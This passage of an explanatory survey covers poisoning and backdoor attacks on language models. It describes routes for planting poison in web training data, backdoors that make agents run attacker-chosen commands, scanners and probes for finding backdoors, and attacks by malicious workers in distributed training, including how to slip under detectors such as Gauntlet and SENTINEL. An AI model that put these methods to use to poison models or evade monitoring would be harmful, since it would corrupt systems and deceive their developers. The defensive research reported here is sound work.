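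In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an AI agent's calls to software tools with up to 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Voting also cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But with 100 models, each token takes 100 predictions instead of one. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this considerably faster but weakens the guarantees.

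## Language models trained on text from the open web

Partition voting requires training many models, which is rarely practical for large language models because training even one takes enormous computing power. Developers therefore try to keep poisoned data out of the training set, or to find and undo its effects afterwards.

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it copied from the web. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, using much smaller sets of example conversations and ratings. The developer controls the computers and usually the post-training data, but anyone who can publish on the web can try to add to the pretraining data. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows little about how the developer trains the model and wants to plant a backdoor that ordinary tests won't reveal. Recovery can be very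 slow. As Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

### From a web page to a training set

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text from these pages, then discard duplicates and whatever looks poorly written. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, describes a collection that started with 252.6 billion documents, which one person checking a document per second would need about 8,000 years to get through.

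Other datasets, especially of captioned pictures, are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can change the pictures after the list is made. Domain names are rented, and when a rental lapses, anyone can rent the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 of the 400 million pictures made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

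To learn whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains listed in ten of them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

Wikipedia is vulnerable to well-timed malicious edits. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently. The program went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Using these predictions and data on how long past vandalism had stayed up, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to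 the English Wikipedia would have got into the copy. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably reduce these figures.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's training collection, so Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections as a route into the rest of the web. They replaced real comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting anything online, and followed the pages through a standard pipeline.

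| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements did not work for attackers because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

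Some people already publish material intended to disrupt AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that do this. One serves text and code with deliberate mistakes, and the other two trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from these tools, and one page had reached FineWeb, a widely used training set. This tiny amount shows that such material can enter training data, but not that it has changed any model.

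### The same 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the percentage of data they poisoned, often 0.1%. If attacks needed a fixed percentage to succeed, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

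They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

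The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 10 means each token is as hard to guess as one of ten equally likely options. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

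The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares the 250 documents with the number needed to poison 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
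| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet both learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. One plausible reason is that the trigger is so rare that training on clean text never corrects what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn more from each example.

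Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a different backdoor in an experiment that took less compute. They trained a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they poisoned the fine-tuning of finished chatbots so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

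Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors. After poisoning Pythia until the German backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to find a rule. For the chatbots, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

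### More harmful behaviour and larger models

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to teach models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. They did not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or leak a user's files, or that their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They also did not test the largest models. Their biggest had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture with 13.73 trillion unique tokens, more than 50 times as many. The number of documents needed may stay constant up to that scale, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

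A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could make an AI agent run a program chosen by the attacker, a much more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

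The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare trigger that the attacker has to place in text the agent reads worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

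These attacks used far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to about 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, though even a low success rate could matter for an agent with many users. They did not try such small amounts with the ordinary-text trigger. The near-constant number of documents needed to produce gibberish is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for more complicated behaviour.

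Larger models are not always more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias after clean post-training, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both studies used small models by current standards and found opposite trends, so their results don't establish what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

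### Checking that the data is what it was

The earliest defence in the pipeline is to verify the source of each item. Against expired domains, Carlini and colleagues propose a *cryptographic hash*, a kind of checksum:

1. The maintainer of the dataset runs each picture through a formula that produces a short code, and publishes the code beside the address.
2. Anyone who later downloads the picture calculates its code again.
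3. If the two codes differ, the downloader discards the picture.

Changing even one pixel of a picture changes its code, and an attacker cannot practically make a different picture with the same code. The check takes little computation, but it can discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available pictures, although websites had often resized or re-encoded them for innocent reasons. A code that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft pictures that fool it.

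The check also fails if users skip it or if the page was already poisoned when the maintainer calculated the hash. When Carlini and colleagues examined the ten datasets, only two, both older collections of faces, came with hashes, and most of the programs for downloading those two didn't check them. Carlini and colleagues reported the problem and added an optional check to the most popular download program. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the report, but several datasets published later still had none.

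For Wikipedia, they suggest having the copying program visit articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could no longer time an edit. Because editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of articles would then be safe from a malicious edit made at a random moment. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on past edits, a one-day wait would catch 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

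Neither change helps much with articles few people watch, or with edits that look correct to a human reader. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring an edit. The rest of the web has no trusted editors and no original copy to compare against. Carlini and colleagues mention accepting a fact or caption only if many websites agree on it, and Hu and colleagues suggest giving anonymous text less weight. Neither paper measures how well its idea would work.

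### Removing copies and poor text

Developers remove duplicates mainly to save computation and to stop a model from memorising repeated passages. Exact deduplication calculates a hash of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that this reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a reduction from 245 billion web pages to 97 billion. *Olmo 3* also searches for near-identical documents and for passages repeated across documents.

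These steps should stop an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times, because only one copy will remain. Poisoned comments are harder to catch this way. In the test by Graf and colleagues, deduplicating whole documents did not change how many of them survived, presumably because the text around each one was different.

Filters then remove pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly on a quality classifier. In the same test, the filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments and about 93% of the pages with ordinary comments. They removed pages mostly because of the rest of the page, and hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones.

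Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in filters for computer code. Two-thirds of the samples from the tool that serves deliberate mistakes contained made-up facts or faulty code, yet a public filtering pipeline accepted them almost as often as real code. Such pipelines check a document's form but not whether it is true. Removing hazardous knowledge is easier in one respect, because filters can look for particular subjects, whereas poisoned text can be about anything.

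Stricter filters would also remove more good text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a common set of rules at its usual settings would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens from pages on science, code and mathematics. That comes to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the whole mixture.

Filtering out most of the poisoned documents may also not be enough. If an attacker submits 10,000 documents to the filter and needs 250 to reach the training set, the filter has to stop more than 97.5% of them. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary text, which makes it hard for a filter to detect.

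Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. An accurate rewrite preserves a page's false claims along with its true ones. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who can't be sure that the data is clean can examine the trained model. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because they would have to include its trigger by chance. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger can be as ordinary as the current year appearing in the model's instructions. A test can also miss a backdoor if it is run too early. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of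 a conversation, but became active once clean post-training had taught the model that format.

Backdoor scanners try to work out the trigger from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, which runs the model without retraining it and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that insert insecure code, where the output varies. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

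Another method finds text that resembles the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one test model repeated a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. A reviewer would get a strong hint but would still have to find the exact trigger.

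A defender can also watch the model while it runs, using a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes distinguished models about to misbehave from models behaving normally with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. But researchers had planted the backdoors in those models themselves, and an attacker who knew about the probe might train a backdoor to evade it. The same caution applies to the scanner, since the reported results don't include an attack designed to evade it.

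### Training the backdoor away

The obvious remedy for a suspected backdoor is more training on clean data. How well this works depends on whether that data is related to the hidden behaviour.

Souly and colleagues took the models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, similar training reduced it almost to zero. But these examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a real defender may not know which behaviour to correct.

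Hu and colleagues' post-training was closer to what an unsuspecting developer would do. Their 4-billion-parameter agent learned first from example conversations, then from preferences between safer and less safe answers, and finally from trial and error on computer tasks. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Nothing in the clean data dealt with the trigger, so the training did not push the model to unlearn its response to it.

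*Latent adversarial training* is a more specialised remedy, adapted from the adversarial training used for image classifiers. It searches for the worst change to the model's internal signals, rather than to its input, and trains the model to behave properly despite that change. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a version aimed at particular bad behaviour improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but the method doesn't guarantee that a backdoor has gone.

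Clean data and complete removal are both hard to guarantee, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Whatever the trigger, the attack has to end in an action that someone can block.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a harmless-looking poison work. Developers have generally assumed that clean data weakens a poison or, as in the 250-document experiments, has no effect on it.

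In one study's main experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples that contained numbers and no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these examples and asked it everyday questions. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

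They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The effect relies on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. Subliminal learning normally requires both models to start from the same base model.

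Longer training does not explain the result. A copy trained on the poison alone for just as many steps gave no German answers, and training on 20 times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4% German answers. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers.

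Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so the examples don't show which of the two goes with German. The model links German mostly to the task, which is more prominent but doesn't appear in everyday questions. The clean examples show the same task without German, so German can only go with the name.

A simple formula describes this:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

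L is the strength of the German habit in ordinary conversation when the name appears, as a fraction of its strength in the original German-speaking model. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link German to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the close match with the experiment isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

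The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. Qwen3-8B trained on 600 examples with outdated bird names, all requested by "Michael", adopted a 19th-century manner in 8.1% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that to 71.9%. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, clean examples raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that were never poisoned.

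These experiments were small. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two models with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, mostly by training small add-ons instead of the whole network, and did no pretraining. With 100,000 clean examples, the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones, or 0.5% of the data. That is some 3,000 times the share that the 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Adding clean data also began to weaken the effect once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Poisoned web pages are usually much rarer than that, so the finding is more relevant to fine-tuning than to pretraining for now.

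Clean training examples can weaken a backdoor if they include its trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, fine-tuned models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to show an unwanted trait, such as giving dangerous medical advice, when a particular prompt asked for it. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with good ones reduced the trait roughly in proportion but did not eliminate it. The researchers knew the trigger because they had written it, whereas a defender facing an unknown attacker would have to find it first.

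Clarke and colleagues' result implies that a developer who tests a batch of data by itself can wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Screening individual examples can also miss problems, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), where training data passed safety screening and still made a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where each example came from, such as distinctive templates or tags naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from different sources. They have not yet tested whether this works.

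## Language models trained on strangers' computers

A developer who trains on web text usually still controls the computers that do the training. Some developers instead let outside computers, called workers or peers, do the training and send back the results, either because a large model needs more hardware than they own or because the data has to stay on other people's devices.

The developer still chooses the starting model, the training procedure and often the data. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the procedure and runs one or more of the workers, called Byzantine workers, which can send back any numbers. Some attackers want to ruin the model or plant a backdoor, while others want to get paid without doing the work.

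### One bad number in an average

In the simplest arrangement, every worker holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. Each worker then sends the server an *update*, a list of proposed changes with one number per parameter. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version. Averaging works well when the workers are honest because their errors partly cancel.

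Suppose five workers propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100 to one parameter. The mean is −19.2, so averaging lets one worker move the parameter far in the wrong direction. An attacker who can guess that the other four changes add up to 4.0 can produce any mean m by sending 5m − 4. The median is 1.0 whatever the fifth worker sends.

*Robust aggregation* means combining updates by a rule that a minority of workers can't drag wherever they like. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, credit Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) with the first such rule for this kind of training, called Krum:

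1. Assume that at most f of the n workers are malicious.
2. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and add up the squared distances to them.
3. Apply the update with the smallest total and discard the rest.

With five workers and f = 1, each update's score depends on its two closest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01 each, while the update of −100 scores more than 20,000, so Krum applies a change of 1.0. However, Krum discards all but one of the honest workers' updates, which makes each training step noisier.

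### Attacks that stay inside the crowd

Honest updates usually disagree more than this because the workers train on different examples. Suppose five honest workers send 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, which average 1.0, and two attackers both send 0.5. With f = 2, Krum scores each update against its three nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. The attackers' updates each score 0.10, partly because they are close to each other, and the best honest update scores 0.18. Krum therefore applies 0.5, half the correct change. The median is 0.8, which is closer but still too low.

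*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which malicious workers coordinate to shift every parameter by an amount small enough to pass for ordinary disagreement between workers. One round does little harm, but the harm can build up because the attackers can push in the same direction every round, while honest errors vary and tend to cancel over time.

That regularity also makes the attackers detectable. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed using each worker's past updates as well as the latest one. In the example, the honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the attackers, at 0.5 below the honest average, are within the normal range. If the honest errors are independent from round to round, averaging each worker's updates over 25 rounds reduces the honest standard deviation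 to 0.08. The attackers are still 0.5 too low, which is now more than six standard deviations. They can avoid detection by making a smaller change, but then they do less damage.

Looking at workers' history doesn't help identify honest workers whose data is unusual. If one phone's owner writes in Welsh and the others write in English, that phone will look suspicious in every round.

### Millions of phones

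In the standard example of federated learning, a phone's keyboard app learns to predict the next word while everything the user types stays on the phone. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues studied how much damage poisoning could do to such a service under realistic conditions, and found that federated learning was highly robust even with simple, lightweight defences.

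Much of the difference from earlier work comes from how many workers the attacker is assumed to control. Dolatabadi and colleagues list eight papers on Byzantine workers that assume between 19% and 47% are malicious. In a service with 10 million phones, an attacker would have to compromise two million to control 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks meant to make the model worse for everyone, so their result is less reassuring about backdoors. It is also of little use for judging projects with only 20 workers, where a single attacker is 5% of the total.

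Robust aggregation also conflicts with privacy. An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so some services use *secure aggregation*, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Suppose three phones have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and −100. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 700, 300 and 500, the server might receive 1,001, −198.9 and −900. The secret numbers cancel when the server adds these values, leaving the correct sum of −97.9. But the server can't take a median, run Krum or keep a history of each worker, because the individual updates are hidden. A phone can attach a cryptographic proof that its update is within a size limit, which would stop the −100 but not a small coordinated shift.

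### Checking whether an update helps

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could help train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters released in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the project as the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. Peers registered on a blockchain called Bittensor, which paid them in tokens. In each round, a peer trained its copy of the model for about 20 minutes, compressed the total change in the parameters more than 146-fold and uploaded it. Exchanging updates took another 70 seconds.

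The defence, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier paper by much of the same team, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Robust aggregation compares updates with one another. Gauntlet instead has a *validator*, a computer that scores the peers, try out some of the updates:

1. The validator checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the peer's copy of the model is current. In the earlier paper, each failure cut part of the peer's score by a quarter.
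2. It measures the model's loss on a small sample of training data before and after applying the peer's update.
3. It repeats this on data that it had assigned to the peer and compares the two improvements.
4. It ranks the peers it has tested in that round and updates a running rating for each.
5. It selects the peers with the best overall scores. Before averaging, their updates are rescaled relative to the median size.

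The loss test in step 2 is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where θ is the current model, Δ the peer's update, D the data sample and β a small step size. A positive score means that the update improved the model. The −100 in the first example would get a very bad score.

Step 3 deals with peers that copy. Updates are visible to everyone, so a peer could upload someone else's and pass the loss test. But if a peer trained on its assigned data, its update should improve the model more on that data than on a random sample. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. An honest peer's average drifts towards 1. A copier gets +1 about half the time, so its average stays near 0. The validator multiplies this average by the peer's rating, which brings a copier's result close to 0.

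The validator ranks peers because loss scores vary from round to round, even for a peer that does nothing differently. Within a single round, though, peers that had processed more data reliably scored better. The validator therefore uses a rating system like those for competitive games, which can compare players who rarely meet. In the earlier paper's training run for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, validators tested only five peers per round.

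Rescaling is a last line of defence against a peer that behaves well until it is selected and then sends an enormous change. In the example, the sizes of the five changes are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100, so the median is 1.0. Rescaling the attacker's change from −100 to −1.0, to match the median size, raises the mean from −19.2 to 0.6. The attacker still lowers the mean, but by no more than a peer sending a change of median size could.

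Gauntlet relies on some central parties. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest deposit on the blockchain chose which peers' updates to use, and all updates passed through a commercial cloud provider.

Another way to discourage cheating is to require a deposit. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes a scheme in which a checker occasionally recalculates a worker's update, and the worker loses the deposit if the update is wrong. If skipping the work saves a dollar and the checker tests one update in 100, cheating loses money on average when the deposit is more than $100. The recalculation has to allow some tolerance, because the same training step can give slightly different numbers on different machines. Workers also have to tie up money to take part. Deposits deter freeloaders better than saboteurs, who may be willing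 to lose the money to damage a model.

### How good the model was

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. About 31% of the updates were computed but not used, partly because of the defence and partly because the organisers kept a few spare peers to replace any that dropped out.

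The table compares the model with two models of similar size trained in data centres, and with INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that approved participants trained over the internet. Each score is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly without examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
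| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
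| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less training data than either. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in data, training recipe and how they split text into tokens. These differences can affect scores substantially. On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both data-centre models, before a short final phase of training on higher-quality data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the best models of 2026.

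The comparison is evidence that an open group of peers can train a decent large model. It is weaker evidence about security, because the report includes no tests with deliberate attackers and doesn't say how many peers, if any, tried to do harm. The earlier paper simulated a peer that processed twice the usual data and one that had fallen three rounds behind. Gauntlet rated the first above an ordinary peer and the second below, but neither was trying to cheat.

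### A backdoor the loss check can't see

A peer could train properly on its assigned data but mix in a few documents that plant a backdoor with a rare trigger. The training on assigned data would still lower the loss, most of all on that data, and the update would be a normal size. Gauntlet's measurements would not distinguish this peer from an honest one, so the peer would get paid.

Like ordinary safety tests, the loss test can miss a backdoor because its data rarely include the trigger. If one document in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that document by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. That increase is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between small samples. The peer can also run the loss test on its own computer first and weaken the backdoor until the update passes.

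Averaging dilutes the attack, since the peer supplies only about one update in 17. But, as with poisoned web text, training on clean data may not remove the backdoor, and the peer can repeat the attack over thousands of rounds. Unlike someone planting text on the web, the peer also sees the current model in every round. Neither paper tests such an attack, so its success rate is unknown. In the earlier paper, Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious peers.

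Recovery would take a lot of computation. The updates are stored with reliable timestamps, so an investigator who discovered the attack could find everything the peer had sent. But every later update from an honest peer started from a model that already contained the backdoor. The safest repair would be to go back to a copy saved before the peer joined and repeat all the training since then.

### When each computer holds only some layers

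A 72-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on an ordinary graphics card, so *pipeline parallelism* cuts the model into stages of a few layers each and gives every worker one stage. A worker receives *activations*, the model's intermediate results, from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes its output to the next stage. Gradients then travel back through the stages.

An attacker in an early stage can send false activations, which corrupt the computations in every later stage. Honest workers in those later stages may then look malicious because their inputs are bad. Krum doesn't help, because it chooses among complete updates for the same parameters. One solution is to have two workers do every calculation and compare the answers. This catches every attack that Dolatabadi and colleagues tried, but it halves the speed of training.

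SENTINEL, their cheaper alternative, puts trusted computers called *verifiers* between the stages:

1. Honest workers train alone for a warm-up period, 1,000 steps in the main tests.
2. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations and another of the gradients. At every step the activation average keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new data, so an average of 2.0 followed by a new value of 2.4 becomes 2.04.
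3. The verifier measures how far each worker's output is from the running average in four ways. One of them, for example, is the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
4. It flags the worker if any of these distances is unusual compared with recent normal ones, and leaves the flagged output out of the running average.
5. It warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest workers for the bad input. On the way back, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient, and training continues.

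The verifier uses the spread of the middle half of recent distances to identify unusual ones. If the lower quartile is 0.9, the median 1.0 and the upper quartile 1.2, that spread is 0.3. The usual rule allows 1.5 times the spread on either side of the median, so the verifier would flag any distance of 0.55 or less, or 1.45 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%.

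A deviation 100 times the threshold gets a worker banned immediately. Otherwise, a worker is banned after five violations, but the verifier forgives one for every 100 clean steps in a row. An attacker who misbehaves only once every 101 steps could therefore avoid a ban indefinitely, although the verifier would still catch each attempt and limit its effect.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

The main tests trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, split into 16 stages of eight. Two of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. The table shows some of the results, with loss measured on held-out text at the end of training.

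| What the malicious workers sent | Share of them caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing malicious | n/a | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
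| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL detected the attacks that would have ruined the model, usually within about seven steps, but missed several weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because an attack too small to detect can do only limited harm. They prove a version of this for a fixed threshold, where the possible harm to training is proportional to the threshold. Even so, a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity, which a developer who had paid for the training would notice.

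The running average was essential. When the researchers compared workers only with the current step's average during an attack that used old activations, 77% of the workers flagged as malicious were honest, and the loss ended at 6.25.

SENTINEL's results were more mixed in harder tests. When three of eight workers were malicious and attacked at the same time by different methods, it detected 92% of them, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. When 176 workers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, it detected 69% of the malicious ones, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. It remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers acted together, but above that level it flagged many more honest workers.

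The paper also tests an adaptive attack, in which the malicious workers kept their own copy of the running average and sent outputs that drifted away from it towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them. But this attack was severe, pushing the loss to 7.8 without SENTINEL, and SENTINEL is good at catching severe attacks. The test would have been more informative if the attackers had tuned the drift to stay just below the threshold.

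### Whom SENTINEL has to trust

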